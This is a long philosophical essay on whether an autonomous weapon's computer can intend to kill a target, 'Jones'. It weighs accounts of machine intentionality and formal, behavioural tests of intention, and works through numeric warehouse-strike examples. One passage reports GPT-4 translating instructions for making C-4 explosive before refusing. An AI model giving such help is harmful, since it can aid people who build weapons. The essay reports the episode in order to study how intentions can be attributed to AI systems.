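The second premise relies on Hector-Neri Castañeda's account, in which intending to do something means thinking, with endorsement, "I shall do it". Baker holds that no name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus can sensibly demand that someone find Laius's killer because he does not know that he is the killer. Similarly, the weapon might store the sentence "Unit 7 is to fire at Jones" and, though it is Unit 7, have no way of thinking "that's me". Baker argues that no amount of third-person information is enough to derive an "I" thought, and that a machine only ever gets third-person information.

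Berkich argues that forming an intention does not require a first-person perspective. He does not claim that anyone can program one. On Davidson's account, which he uses, the belief in Smith's primary reason is about Smith but need not take the form "by swinging this, I will kill Jones". Smith need only believe this of the person who is in fact himself, and a system can meet this condition by representing itself. Berkich also thinks Baker's requirement is too strict for people, because a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds by stopping to think "I shall climb this tree".

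Baker later moved some way in this direction by distinguishing a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. In her example, a dog that has buried a bone reasons, "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog is at the centre of its world without having any concept of itself. The weapon's control state has a similar structure, since "0.4 degrees left" means to the left of where this weapon is pointing, and the state doesn't have to name the weapon. But Baker associates the rudimentary perspective only with the minimal agency of infants and animals. Even if she granted that perspective to the computer, it would not be the moral agent Powers wants.

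Berkich also objects that Baker's idea of a program is too narrow, comparing it to a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk. Real machines can gather information that no programmer gave them, learn by trial and error, and write further programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort". He admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. Davidson, whose account he uses, did not think even animals had beliefs.

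The rovers undermine Baker's claim that a machine has only what its programmer supplies. But they are weaker evidence about meaning, because Searle's clerk could also work out a route from numbers on slips without knowing he was steering anything.

### Intending and freedom

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson concedes far more to the computer than Baker did. She lists five conditions for a moral action and thinks computers plausibly meet four. Their internal states cause outward behaviour, the behaviour has effects, and the effects can fall on a moral patient. They fail the remaining one, which requires mental states that include an "intending to act".

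In Johnson's example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Johnson explains the difference by John's intending, which she says comes from his freedom, though she admits that this is somewhat mysterious. Two identical computers with identical inputs would normally both fire at Jones or both hold fire, leaving no difference for intending to explain. Adding a random number generator could make only one fire, but Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether such randomness resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

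Johnson thinks that learning does not make a computer's intentions its own. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns which methods work best. Its makers may no longer know how it gets into a computer, but it learns as they programmed it to learn. She considers computers "moral entities" and parts of what people do with them, but thinks they can never be moral agents by themselves.

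That conclusion is stronger than her argument supports. If we cannot know whether a computer's indeterminism is like ours, we cannot know that it isn't. Powers makes the opposite mistake when he counts our lack of evidence in the computer's favour. Someone who thinks freedom is compatible with causation would also reject Johnson's account of John and Jack. They could reply that John may have been angrier, or Jack more afraid of prison, so their beliefs and desires were never quite the same. Powers also requires an act of intending, but he does not say that it must come from the kind of freedom Johnson describes.

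### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models only appear to add the choice Johnson finds missing when they give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling rule picks one. Suppose a language model controls the weapon, and after "Jones is at the gate, so I should" it gives "fire" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3. Whether Jones dies then depends on a random draw. Keshet is surely right that such a draw is not a decision, any more than Smith would have decided if he had rolled a die.

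But the main argument doesn't depend on sampling, and an engineer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Keshet holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action, which takes intrinsic intentionality (Keshet's term for original intentionality) and the ability to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that language models have neither, because training rewards them for predicting text, not for grasping meanings or truth, and because they learn words only in relation to other words. Image input helps only a little, since studies find that models often rely on the text and neglect the image.

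The point about training is weaker than it seems. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet we have beliefs. We therefore can't infer what kinds of states a process will produce from what it rewards. In Anthropic's spider experiment, for example, the model had a state that functioned in some ways like a thought about spiders. Keshet can reply that the state still meant nothing to the model. The point about words is also weaker when applied to a weapon that has to follow Jones with its camera to hit him.

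Keshet illustrates derived intentionality with a thermometer, and says that if it wrongly shows 22°C, it is malfunctioning, not mistaken. But a thermometer hanging in the sun can work perfectly and still give the wrong air temperature. Similarly, a targeting system with a mislabelled photograph can make a wrong identification although nothing in it has broken, so ruling out a malfunction doesn't settle whether the system was mistaken. It would be more useful to find out whether the system itself ever treats the identification as an error.

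This suggests a test of Keshet's claim about commitment. Keshet says that a model may tell us to keep our promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. An investigator could tell a copy of the weapon's model that it had shot the wrong man. Keshet's description would fit well if the copy apologised and then made the same identification in the next simulation. It would fit less well if the copy rechecked other identifications that relied on the same photograph and held fire until it had finished. Keshet would probably call this more pattern generation, but the model would at least be using its own error to guide what it did next.

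### What a state does

People who argue that a computer's intentions are its own usually start from what its internal states do. Powers reports that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought existing machines had intentions of their own. One of his two examples is a self-steering vehicle that intends to stay on the road. It creates internal symbols that denote features of the landscape, interprets them and uses them to steer. The other is a chess program, whose symbols denote the pieces and whose moves, in his view, show that it intends to win.

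The vehicle is the better example. It used its camera recording to make the symbol for the next bend's location, which no programmer had supplied, but its aim of staying on the road came from its makers. The same division appears in the Jones case. The computer formed the location representation from light coming from Jones, while the target entry refers to Jones because a commander had him in mind. If any of the three states is the computer's own, the location representation is the strongest candidate and the target entry is the weakest. That is awkward for Powers, because the target entry is what made the machine look like a killer.

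Functionalists think a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it causes. On this view, the target entry counts as a desire if it makes the system search for Jones and fire at him, no matter who typed it. Gudmunsen defends this view for computers by comparing them with companies and other groups, to which the philosophers Christian List, Philip Pettit and Kendy Hess already attribute beliefs and desires. Hess uses a later account of Dretske's, in which a representation is an internal state that carries information and that the system has put together from what it gathered from the world. For example, a wolf combines sights, sounds and smells into a representation of a crippled caribou, which guides its hunt. The location representation easily fits this account.

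Functionalists see no further question about whether the entry "really" means something to the computer. Sceptics will think that this leaves out what they were asking about. The thermostat also remains a problem, because its strip has causes and effects too. A functionalist can say that the thermostat has one very simple state, or can require a richer set of states that work together, but then has to say how rich. The weapon comes much closer to meeting that requirement, because its entry for Jones affects the search, the aim and any second shot, while the strip can only turn the heating on or off.

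Some philosophers who agree that function matters would still deny that the computer has intentions of its own. According to teleosemantics, evolution determines what a state has the function of representing, and the computer did not evolve. Gudmunsen accepts that computers are unlikely to have intentional states if this theory is right. The history of the computer's design could take the place of evolution, but then the designers' purposes would determine what its states mean, and the sceptic would be right that the intentions are not the computer's own. A trained network might avoid this problem, since training keeps changes that improve performance, much as evolution does, and nobody has to decide in advance what each state will represent.

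### The premises that decide it

These writers could agree about everything in the logs and still disagree about whether the computer intended to kill Jones. Each writer's conclusion depends mostly on one premise, and the investigator can test only some of these premises.

| Writer | Deciding premise | What could change the verdict on Jones's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No program is enough to give a state meaning | Evidence that the hardware has the relevant powers of a brain |
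| Baker in 1981 | Intending requires an irreducible "I" | A machine that could think of itself as "I" |
| Johnson | An intending to act comes from human-like freedom | Probably nothing an investigator could find |
| Keshet | The agent must mean what it does and own it as a commitment | Perhaps a system that answers for its errors and changes its conduct |
| Powers | The sceptic has to show that the states mean nothing to the computer | Evidence of a kind that he cannot think of |
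| Simon | Making symbols and using them to guide action is enough | Proof that the weapon did not use its symbols |
| Functionalists | A state's causal role makes it a belief or an intention | Proof that the entry for Jones did not play that role |

The functionalist premise is probably the most useful for a judge, because the replays and exchanges can test it. This does not make it true, and a judge who relies on it should say so. The finding should still distinguish the computer's states by where they came from. If a commander typed Jones's name, the computer worked out where Jones was but carried out someone else's decision that he should die. If a computer trained as a guard singled Jones out without such an instruction, no one else had made that decision, and the intention is much more plausibly the computer's own.

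## Testing what the computer intended to bring about

A judge who cannot tell whether the entry for Jones means anything to the computer can still test what the computer was trying to achieve, by asking what it would have done if Jones had been certain to die whether or not it fired. If it would have held fire, his death was a reason for the shot. If it would have fired anyway, it had some other reason that was enough on its own. A functionalist and a sceptic can agree on the result because it depends only on how the computer chooses, though the sceptic may want to put "intended" in quotation marks.

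The philosopher of law R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, applies a similar test to people. A man named Barrett exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape, and it killed twelve people who lived nearby. The court convicted him of murder because he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. Duff thinks Barrett intended only to make a hole in the wall, because his action would not have failed if nobody had died.

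### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that one can calculate. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were going to grow anyway, she would be just as happy to leave them alone, so she intends to make them grow.

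In a harder example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumour who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The patient dies. The robot caused his death, but it was trying to save him. If he were guaranteed to survive without surgery, the robot would have no reason to operate, whereas guaranteeing his death without surgery would not make withholding it any more attractive.

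### A warehouse with Jones inside

Suppose the computer has to choose between striking a warehouse and holding fire, and Jones is asleep inside. The computer assigns a value of 10 to destroying the warehouse, −1 to carrying out the strike, and 0 to Jones's death. The strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying the warehouse, and any blast that destroys it also kills Jones. The expected value of striking is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the value of holding fire is 0.

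If holding fire would also kill Jones, it would still be worth 0, so the computer did not intend his death. If holding fire would instead destroy the warehouse with the same 0.9 chance, it would be worth 9, because the computer would get the same benefit without the deduction for striking. Since 9 is at least as good as the strike's value of 8, the computer intended to destroy the warehouse.

Suppose a second computer has the opposite values, so that Jones's death is worth 10 and the warehouse nothing. Its strike is also worth 8. But holding fire would be worth 9 if it killed Jones and 0 if it destroyed only the warehouse, so this computer intended his death and the warehouse was a side effect. The two strikes would look the same to anyone watching.

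This assumes that the blast kills Jones directly. If the falling roof kills him instead, the second computer kills him by destroying the warehouse. Guaranteeing the destruction would then bring about his death too, so the computer intended both. Ward and colleagues want means to count as intended in this way, since a robot that sets out to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. The first computer's intention is the same however Jones dies.

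### More than one reason

The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He gains 50 units from each death. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the simple test would imply that he intends neither death.

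The solution is to guarantee outcomes in groups and look for a smallest group whose guarantee removes the reason to act. Every outcome in that group counts as intended. Ward and colleagues use the same method. The table applies it to Jones, assuming that the blast kills him directly. The strike is worth 8 in every row.

| Value of the warehouse | Value of Jones's death | Holding fire if he dies anyway | Holding fire if the warehouse goes anyway | Holding fire if both happen anyway | What the computer intended |
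|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | The destruction |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | The death |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 9 | Both |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | The destruction |

In the third row, the computer would strike to kill Jones even if the warehouse were already going to fall, because a 0.9 chance of gaining 2 outweighs a loss of 1. In the last row it would not, so his death is a bonus for the computer but no part of its reason for striking. This seems right, because people also benefit from things they did not act to bring about.

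### Chance, and the choice of alternatives

The full definition also has to exclude outcomes that the agent wanted but that came about by luck. In Ward and colleagues' example, a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. Sometimes the signal does not arrive and a submarine enters the minefield anyway, which the spy wanted but did not cause. The definition therefore applies to each "setting", meaning one way that all the chance events could turn out. An outcome counts as intended only in settings that belong to a smallest set for which the guarantee is enough.

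The warehouse result still holds under this check. Suppose there are ten equally likely settings and the strike works in nine. Guaranteeing the destruction in any eight of those nine makes holding fire worth 8, so a smallest set has eight members. Each of the nine settings is in at least one such set, so the computer intended the destruction whichever of them occurred. In the tenth setting the warehouse survives, which the computer did not intend.

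But the test can give a strange answer when settings have unequal probabilities. Suppose the computer does not know the weather, and the strike works on both clear nights, which have probability 0.85, and foggy nights, which have probability 0.05. Guaranteeing the destruction on clear nights alone makes holding fire worth 8.5, which is already enough, so the foggy setting belongs to no smallest set. If the night is foggy, then, by this test the computer did not intend to destroy the warehouse, although it fired for the same reason as on any other night. The problem disappears if the modeller divides the clear nights into seventeen settings of 0.05 each. A judge should therefore check that the verdict does not depend on how finely the modeller divided the settings.

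The choice of alternatives matters more, because comparing the strike only with holding fire can miss part of what the computer intended. Suppose the computer could also have sounded a siren, let Jones leave and then fired, with a penalty of 1 for using the siren. That option is worth 7. Without the penalty, it would have been just as good as striking without warning, so the computer also intended to avoid the penalty.

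Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar case, in which someone rescues one person instead of two to avoid ruining his new shoes. They suggest that the comparison may need to include what society regards as the moral choice. Including it is useful for judging the killing of Jones because, although his death is still unintended, it shows the judge how little the computer would have had to give up to spare him.

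### Trying the test on real systems

An investigator will rarely find a line in the software that values a warehouse at 10, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition that does not require knowing the system's values. The investigator fixes the outcome in advance and sees whether the system changes its policy (its rule for choosing what to do). Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system would choose the best policy in every altered situation and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

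Ward and colleagues apply this version to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained system, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another system, trained with the coin in many places, changed its behaviour when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues could not check every possible group of outcomes, which the full definition requires.

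They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana at the start, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple instead. In another conversation, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. Once he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. These are single conversations, so they illustrate the method but do not measure its reliability.

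In one conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once he said he already knew how. But Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

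The same thing could happen with a language model that controls a weapon. Suppose an investigator tells a copy of the model that Jones is already dead, and it refuses to strike the warehouse. Perhaps it only wanted Jones dead, but the message may instead have alerted it that people use the building. The investigator should also tell another copy that Jones is inside and alive. If that copy also refuses, the first refusal is poor evidence that the computer wanted him dead.

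Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition covers very many systems. If any change in output counts as a change of policy, as it does in the GPT-4 tests, then even a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it stops heating when the room is going to be warm anyway. Sceptics about machine intentions can therefore accept every result of the test without giving up their scepticism.

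### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention also starts from the idea of fixing outcomes, but applies it to a variable, such as the condition of the warehouse. An agent intends to bring about an outcome if it acts in order to affect the variable, the outcome is possible given its action, and no other possible value of the variable is better for it. A strike that destroys the warehouse is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to the computer, and one that leaves it standing is worth −1, so the computer intends the destruction. A doctor who removes part of a patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death that follows, because the doctor would prefer the patient to survive.

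Ward and colleagues object to the requirement that the outcome be the best one possible. Suppose that, whatever the computer does, there is a small chance that leaking gas will explode and destroy both the warehouse and the fuel depot next door, an outcome worth 15. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the computer intends the gas explosion, which it cannot affect, but not the ordinary destruction it fired to bring about. The objection seems decisive. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because it allows an agent to intentionally cause only what it believes it can influence.

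Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness measures something else. It starts with how much likelier the action made the bad outcome, compared with an alternative. It then reduces this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

degree of blameworthiness = *d* × (*N* − *m*) / *N*

Here *d* is the increase in probability, and *m* is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if the alternative cost no more. Whoever makes the assessment chooses *N*, which must be larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less the costs matter. When there are several alternatives, the degree is the highest value that any of them gives.

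If the only alternative is to hold fire, the strike raises the probability of Jones's death from 0 to 0.9. Holding fire has a lower cost than the strike, so the degree is the full 0.9. If holding fire would instead expose the computer to an attack, making its cost 3 higher than the strike's, the degree falls to 0.9 × 7/10 = 0.63 when *N* is 10, and to about 0.87 when *N* is 100.

The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a lazy doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a heart condition. They would use the probabilities he would have had after reading it. Suppose the computer's poor sensor gave a 0.01 chance that anyone was in the warehouse, when a proper check would have given 0.5. If the strike kills anyone inside with probability 0.9, the degree is 0.009 using the sensor's estimate and 0.45 using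 the estimate from a proper check.

The computer that intended to kill Jones and the computer that intended to destroy the warehouse both score 0.9, because the formula ignores intention. Similarly, a man who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy, in this technical sense, for the one death. The score measures how far the agent could have avoided the outcome without an unreasonable sacrifice. A judge cannot conclude from the score alone that anyone deserves blame.

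### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure intention without using the agent's values at all. They compare its policy with the policies that would make the event most and least likely:

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

*P* is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest probabilities the agent could have achieved. The denominator is the "scope of agency", or how much the agent could have changed that probability. If the computer could have made the probability of Jones's death anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and its policy made it 0.7, the quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

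They tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck blocks the view and the road is slippery. They took a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, if the scope was at least 0.5. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, because even a very different driver could have done little to change the outcome on that road. They then varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Across the original scene and twenty variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope reached 0.50, which they took as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. Two other driving programs had quotients of 0.14 and 0.53 in the same analysis. The result for the second was still inconclusive after a hundred scenes.

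The method is good at distinguishing a bad driver from an unlucky one, but it cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect. When the computer strikes the warehouse for its own sake, Jones's death is worth nothing to it. But striking gives him a 0.9 probability of dying, the highest either option allows, while holding fire gives him 0. The quotient for his death is 1 and the scope is 0.9. By this method, these figures are excellent evidence that the computer intended to kill him.

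Varying the scene could help. If Jones were across the street and the computer still struck the warehouse, the quotient for his death would drop. But the automatic procedure that varies features such as the road keeps only scenes in which the event, here Jones's death, still occurs, so an expert might have to add this one by hand. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention, partly because the method cannot establish what the agent believed. It also requires an accurate model of the surroundings. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) nevertheless presents the two measures as a way to help determine responsibility when an autonomous system has caused harm. They could help in Jones's case, but only if the judge treats a high quotient as a reason to look for an aim and not as proof of one.

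### Intention as a matter of degree or design

Two proposals from 2026 treat intention as a matter of degree. One of them, Chiappetta and Mahari's *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and averages the scores. Suppose Jones's computer gets 4 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 1 for volition, 4 for temporal commitment and 2 for coherence. Its average of 2.4 puts it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. If its makers erased its memory every night, its temporal commitment might fall to 1, and the new average of 1.8 would put it at level 1. Chiappetta and Mahari call intentionality a design decision because developers can choose how persistently a system pursues its goals, and they argue that developers should add human oversight as the level rises.

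They say that nobody has validated the scale. It also can't be used to decide the judge's question of what the computer intended to bring about, because a computer built to kill Jones and one built to destroy warehouses could get identical scores.

In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts look for intention in the statistics of behaviour. On their account, an action is more intentional if the agent had alternatives available, resisted distractions and acted in a way that its past actions help to predict. It should also be possible to predict the action from several events in the surroundings together, but not from any one of them alone.

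Pandžić and colleagues measure live alternatives by entropy, the uncertainty about the next action given the surroundings. A weapon that fires half the time in a given situation has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that always fires has an entropy of 0. This measure therefore counts the second weapon as less intentional, although it may be more determined to kill. They stress that none of the five measures is enough alone, and a weapon that fired at random would score low on the others. A simple program that shoots whenever it recognises a listed face would score low on several of them, because a single event, the face match, predicts the shot. They have not yet tested the account on actual systems.

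### Killing someone without intending his death

If the computer struck the warehouse knowing that Jones was inside, it sounds wrong to call his death an accident merely because it was unintended. Duff explains why by distinguishing what a person intends from what he does intentionally. Barrett did not act in order to kill, but if he was certain that his bomb would kill, he killed intentionally, because he went ahead despite a strong reason not to.

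An agent can foresee an effect of its action without bringing it about intentionally. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows that he will leave footprints, but it would be odd to say that he marks the snow intentionally unless there is a reason to leave it unmarked. Whether there is such a reason is not up to him. Duff's example is an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will ruin the student's career. People can agree about everything the examiner knew and wanted and still disagree about whether she ruined the career intentionally, because they disagree about what an examiner ought to take into account.

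Jones's death matters to us, even though the first computer gives it no weight. If the computer was sure that destroying the warehouse would kill him, it meets Duff's conditions about foresight and relevance. Duff's account also requires that we can properly ask the agent to justify itself, and no test of the computer's choices can establish that. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention deliberately leaves out foreseen side effects. Lawyers sometimes count them as intended, under the name "oblique intention", which matters when a court considers mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most serious crimes require.

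A supposed side effect can also be suspiciously close to the aim. Duff imagines someone who beheads Pat to test a new guillotine and insists that her death was only a side effect. The computer's maker might claim that the computer intended only to stop Jones moving. An investigator can test this by simulating a case in which Jones lies still but survives. If the computer fires again, the maker is probably wrong. If it doesn't, the computer may have intended only the injury, though few judges would think it much less blameworthy.

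### False beliefs and unknown values

An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs, so Ward and colleagues calculate them in the agent's own model of the world. If the computer wrongly believes that the warehouse is empty, its model does not include Jones's death, and the result is "not intended". The result is the same for a computer that knew he was there and fired anyway. The investigator needs other evidence to distinguish these cases, such as a probe that detects whether the system represented a man inside.

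The definition is just as sensitive to values. Suppose the designers gave Jones's death a penalty of 8. The strike is then worth 0.9 × (10 − 8) − 1 = 0.8, and the computer still fires. Neither this computer nor one that gave his death no weight intended to kill him, but a judge would surely want to know which of the two did. The investigator can find out by lowering the value of the warehouse. If it is worth only 8, the computer with the penalty holds fire because the strike is now worth −1, while the computer without the penalty still fires because the strike is worth 6.2.

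Some systems have no values to discover. A system that follows a fixed rule, such as "when the system locates a listed person, issue the command", does not compare a strike with the alternatives. An investigator could invent values that would make the rule the best choice, but many different sets of values would fit, and only some would make Jones's death the aim. It would be more sensible to ask why the system's designers chose the rule.

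### The choice and the movement

All these definitions concern a choice between actions, or a pattern of such choices, and none describes what steers the weapon once it moves. Ward and colleagues say explicitly that they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, which differs from intentional action.

A missile can track one thing even though the computer chose the strike to destroy another. Suppose the missile steers by the signal from Jones's phone because this is the easiest way to find the warehouse where he sleeps. If Jones moved during a simulated strike, the missile would follow him, so the tracking test would show that his location was guiding its movement. But the computer would not have fired if the warehouse had been about to collapse anyway, because it chose the strike to destroy the warehouse.

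Suppose instead that the second computer decides to strike in order to kill Jones, but a faulty relay launches the missile before the computer can send the command. Its values and probabilities are the same as they would have been if the command had caused the launch. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore chose the strike with the intention of killing Jones, even though its decision did not cause the launch.

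Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Davidson's climber, a human case much like Smith's dropped hammer. The climber thinks of saving himself by letting go of his companion's rope, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. They say he did not let go intentionally, because on their definition an agent intends an action only if it could have done something else, and at that moment he could not. The answer is right, but it depends on the modeler first deciding to list only one available action. To know that the climber had lost control of his hand, or that the computer had lost control of its missile, an investigator has to look at what caused the movement.

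## Choosing between a component and the whole system

So far "the computer" has meant whatever contains the location, target and command representations. But these representations are in different parts of the computer. A sensor program holds Jones's position, a database holds the target list, and a firing controller moves the weapon. A judge deciding what killed Jones for a reason could name one of these parts, the computer that contains them, or a larger system that includes its operators.

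### No part has all three states

The main argument for choosing the whole computer is that it both represents that Jones is to be killed and moves the weapon, while no single component does both. The sensor program represents where Jones is, but not that he is to be killed, since the same program could run in a rescue robot. The target list represents that he is to be killed, but it can't move anything. The firing controller moves the weapon, but it may represent only an angle.

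This assumes that something acted for a reason, which may be false. Suppose Ann notices Jones in a café and writes it in her diary. Bill, who has never met her, wishes Jones were dead. Carl fires at the café window for a bet and kills Jones. Between them they have a belief about where Jones is, a desire for his death and an intention to shoot, but they do not form a larger agent that murdered him, because these states had nothing to do with one another. In the computer, a rule takes the name from the list and the position from the sensors, and issues the command because of both. That connection makes it reasonable to look for an agent larger than the parts, and without it, putting the parts in one metal box would not be enough.

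The premise that no part has all three states also depends on how the computer is built. A designer could put the sensor program, the list and the firing rule on one chip, leaving only a battery, a casing and some wheels in the rest of the computer. The chip would resemble Smith's brain, which presumably holds his belief, his desire and his intention. We still say that Smith, not his brain, killed Jones. In a large trained network there may be no separate parts to choose between, because the same activations can serve the search, the aim and the second shot.

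### The clerk who learns the rulebook

Some critics of Searle's Chinese room argument use the same reasoning about parts and wholes when they say that the whole room understands Chinese, though the clerk inside does not. Philosophers call this the systems reply. If this reply is right, an engineer who opens the firing controller and finds only angles has examined just one part, and the whole system could still have an intention.

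Searle answered that the clerk could memorise the rulebook, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. In the Jones case, the clerk would memorise the target numbers, hear the camera's numbers through an earpiece and pull the lever when they matched. The whole targeting program would be inside him, yet he would have no idea that he was shooting at anybody.

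But the clerk might contain states that he can't report. Smith's visual system uses the slightly different images in his two eyes to work out how far away Jones's head is, and Smith could not describe the calculation. So even if the clerk doesn't know where Jones is, the process he carries out might still represent it. Searle also complained, rightly, that the systems reply assumes that the system understands. The reply blocks an argument against the whole computer's having intentions, but gives no argument that it has them.

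Searle worried, using the example of water, that everything would end up with a mind. The same worry arises here about stomachs and livers, because they also process information. A functionalist, at least, can distinguish the computer from them by its linked representations of Jones.

### The mereological fallacy

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to neuroscientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. They argue that people do these things, and they call crediting the brain with them the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Their argument seems to favour choosing the whole system. On this view, it is a mistake to say that the firing controller decided to kill Jones, much as it would be a mistake to say that a clock's mainspring tells the time.

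Some properties belong to both a part and the whole. If Smith's nose is sunburnt, so is Smith. Bennett and Hacker therefore need a reason to treat belief and intention differently. They take it from Wittgenstein, who held that we can ascribe these only to a living human being and to what behaves like one. We learn to say that someone wants a drink by seeing him look around, reach and complain, and a brain does none of these things.

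Bennett and Hacker's argument doesn't help Powers much. It rules out attributing the intention to the controller, because the controller doesn't behave like a human being. But the whole system, a computer with one camera and one gun, doesn't either, so the argument gives no grounds for attributing the intention to the system.

Dennett replied that scientists are right to attribute weaker versions of belief and decision to parts of the brain, provided that the parts are simpler than the person they help to explain. An engineer who says "the sensor program thought Brown was Jones" is doing the same thing, and his colleagues understand what he means. He would be wrong only if he then treated the program as though it had taken part in a killing.

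### Three modules and one shot

List and Pettit's theory of group agency explains more exactly how a whole can differ from its parts. It grew out of a puzzle about courts with several judges, where a majority can accept each premise of a verdict while a majority rejects the verdict, and the same can happen among a machine's components.

Suppose the computer has three modules, each with its own sensors and its own copy of the orders. Each one judges whether Jones is here and whether he is an authorised target. The rule is to fire if both are true.

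| | Jones is here | Jones is an authorised target | Would fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module B | Yes | No | No |
| Module C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If the computer takes a vote on each premise and then applies the rule, it fires. If each module applies the rule first and the computer then takes a vote on firing, it does not fire. The modules' judgments are the same in both cases, so whether Jones is killed depends on which procedure the engineers chose.

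If we add a third premise, "nobody else is in the way", the computer can fire when no module would. This happens if A rejects only the new premise, B rejects only the premise that Jones is authorised, and C rejects only the premise that he is here. Each premise still passes 2 to 1, so the computer fires, against the judgement of all three modules. List (2021) mentions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a group of people can likewise hold an attitude that none of its members holds. The members' attitudes still determine the group's, but the group's attitude on one question can depend on the members' attitudes on others. An investigator who wants to find out whether the computer "judged" that it should fire therefore needs the modules' votes on every premise and the rule for combining them, rather than a count of the modules in favour of firing.

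The two-premise case also shows that a module can help cause the shot without favouring it. Module B would have held fire, but if it had voted no on "Jones is here", that premise would have failed 2 to 1 and Jones would have lived. C's yes vote on his authorisation was also necessary. An investigator who replayed the decision, changing one vote at a time, would find that all four yes votes were needed and might wrongly conclude that all three modules favoured killing Jones.

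Voting on the shot is more cautious than voting on the premises. Whenever two modules would fire, both modules accept both premises, so each premise also has a majority. Voting on the shot can therefore prevent shots that voting on the premises would allow, but it never allows additional ones.

| Situation | Chance of firing, voting on premises | Chance of firing, voting on the shot |
|---|---|---|
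| Jones is here and authorised | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Jones is here but not authorised | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Jones is neither here nor authorised | 0.08% | 0.03% |

With these figures, the extra caution blocks four in every hundred authorised shots and prevents one unauthorised shot for about every 230 times Jones is there without being authorised. Real modules trained on the same photographs would tend to make the same mistakes, so the voting would protect Jones less under either procedure.

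What the modules vote on also affects whether the computer as a whole has a reason for firing. If they vote on the premises, the computer itself judges that Jones is here and that he is authorised, and it fires because of those judgements. That looks like a belief and a goal in Davidson's sense, held by the computer and not merely by module A. If the modules vote only on the shot, the result is just a yes or no. Two modules could have voted yes after locating Jones in different rooms, so the computer would have no single view of where he was. If it also tallies votes on the premises, its record in the example would contain the inconsistent judgements that Jones is here, that he is authorised, that it should fire if both are true, and that it should not fire. The more cautious design therefore gives a less coherent account of its decisions, though a judge might reasonably prefer it anyway.

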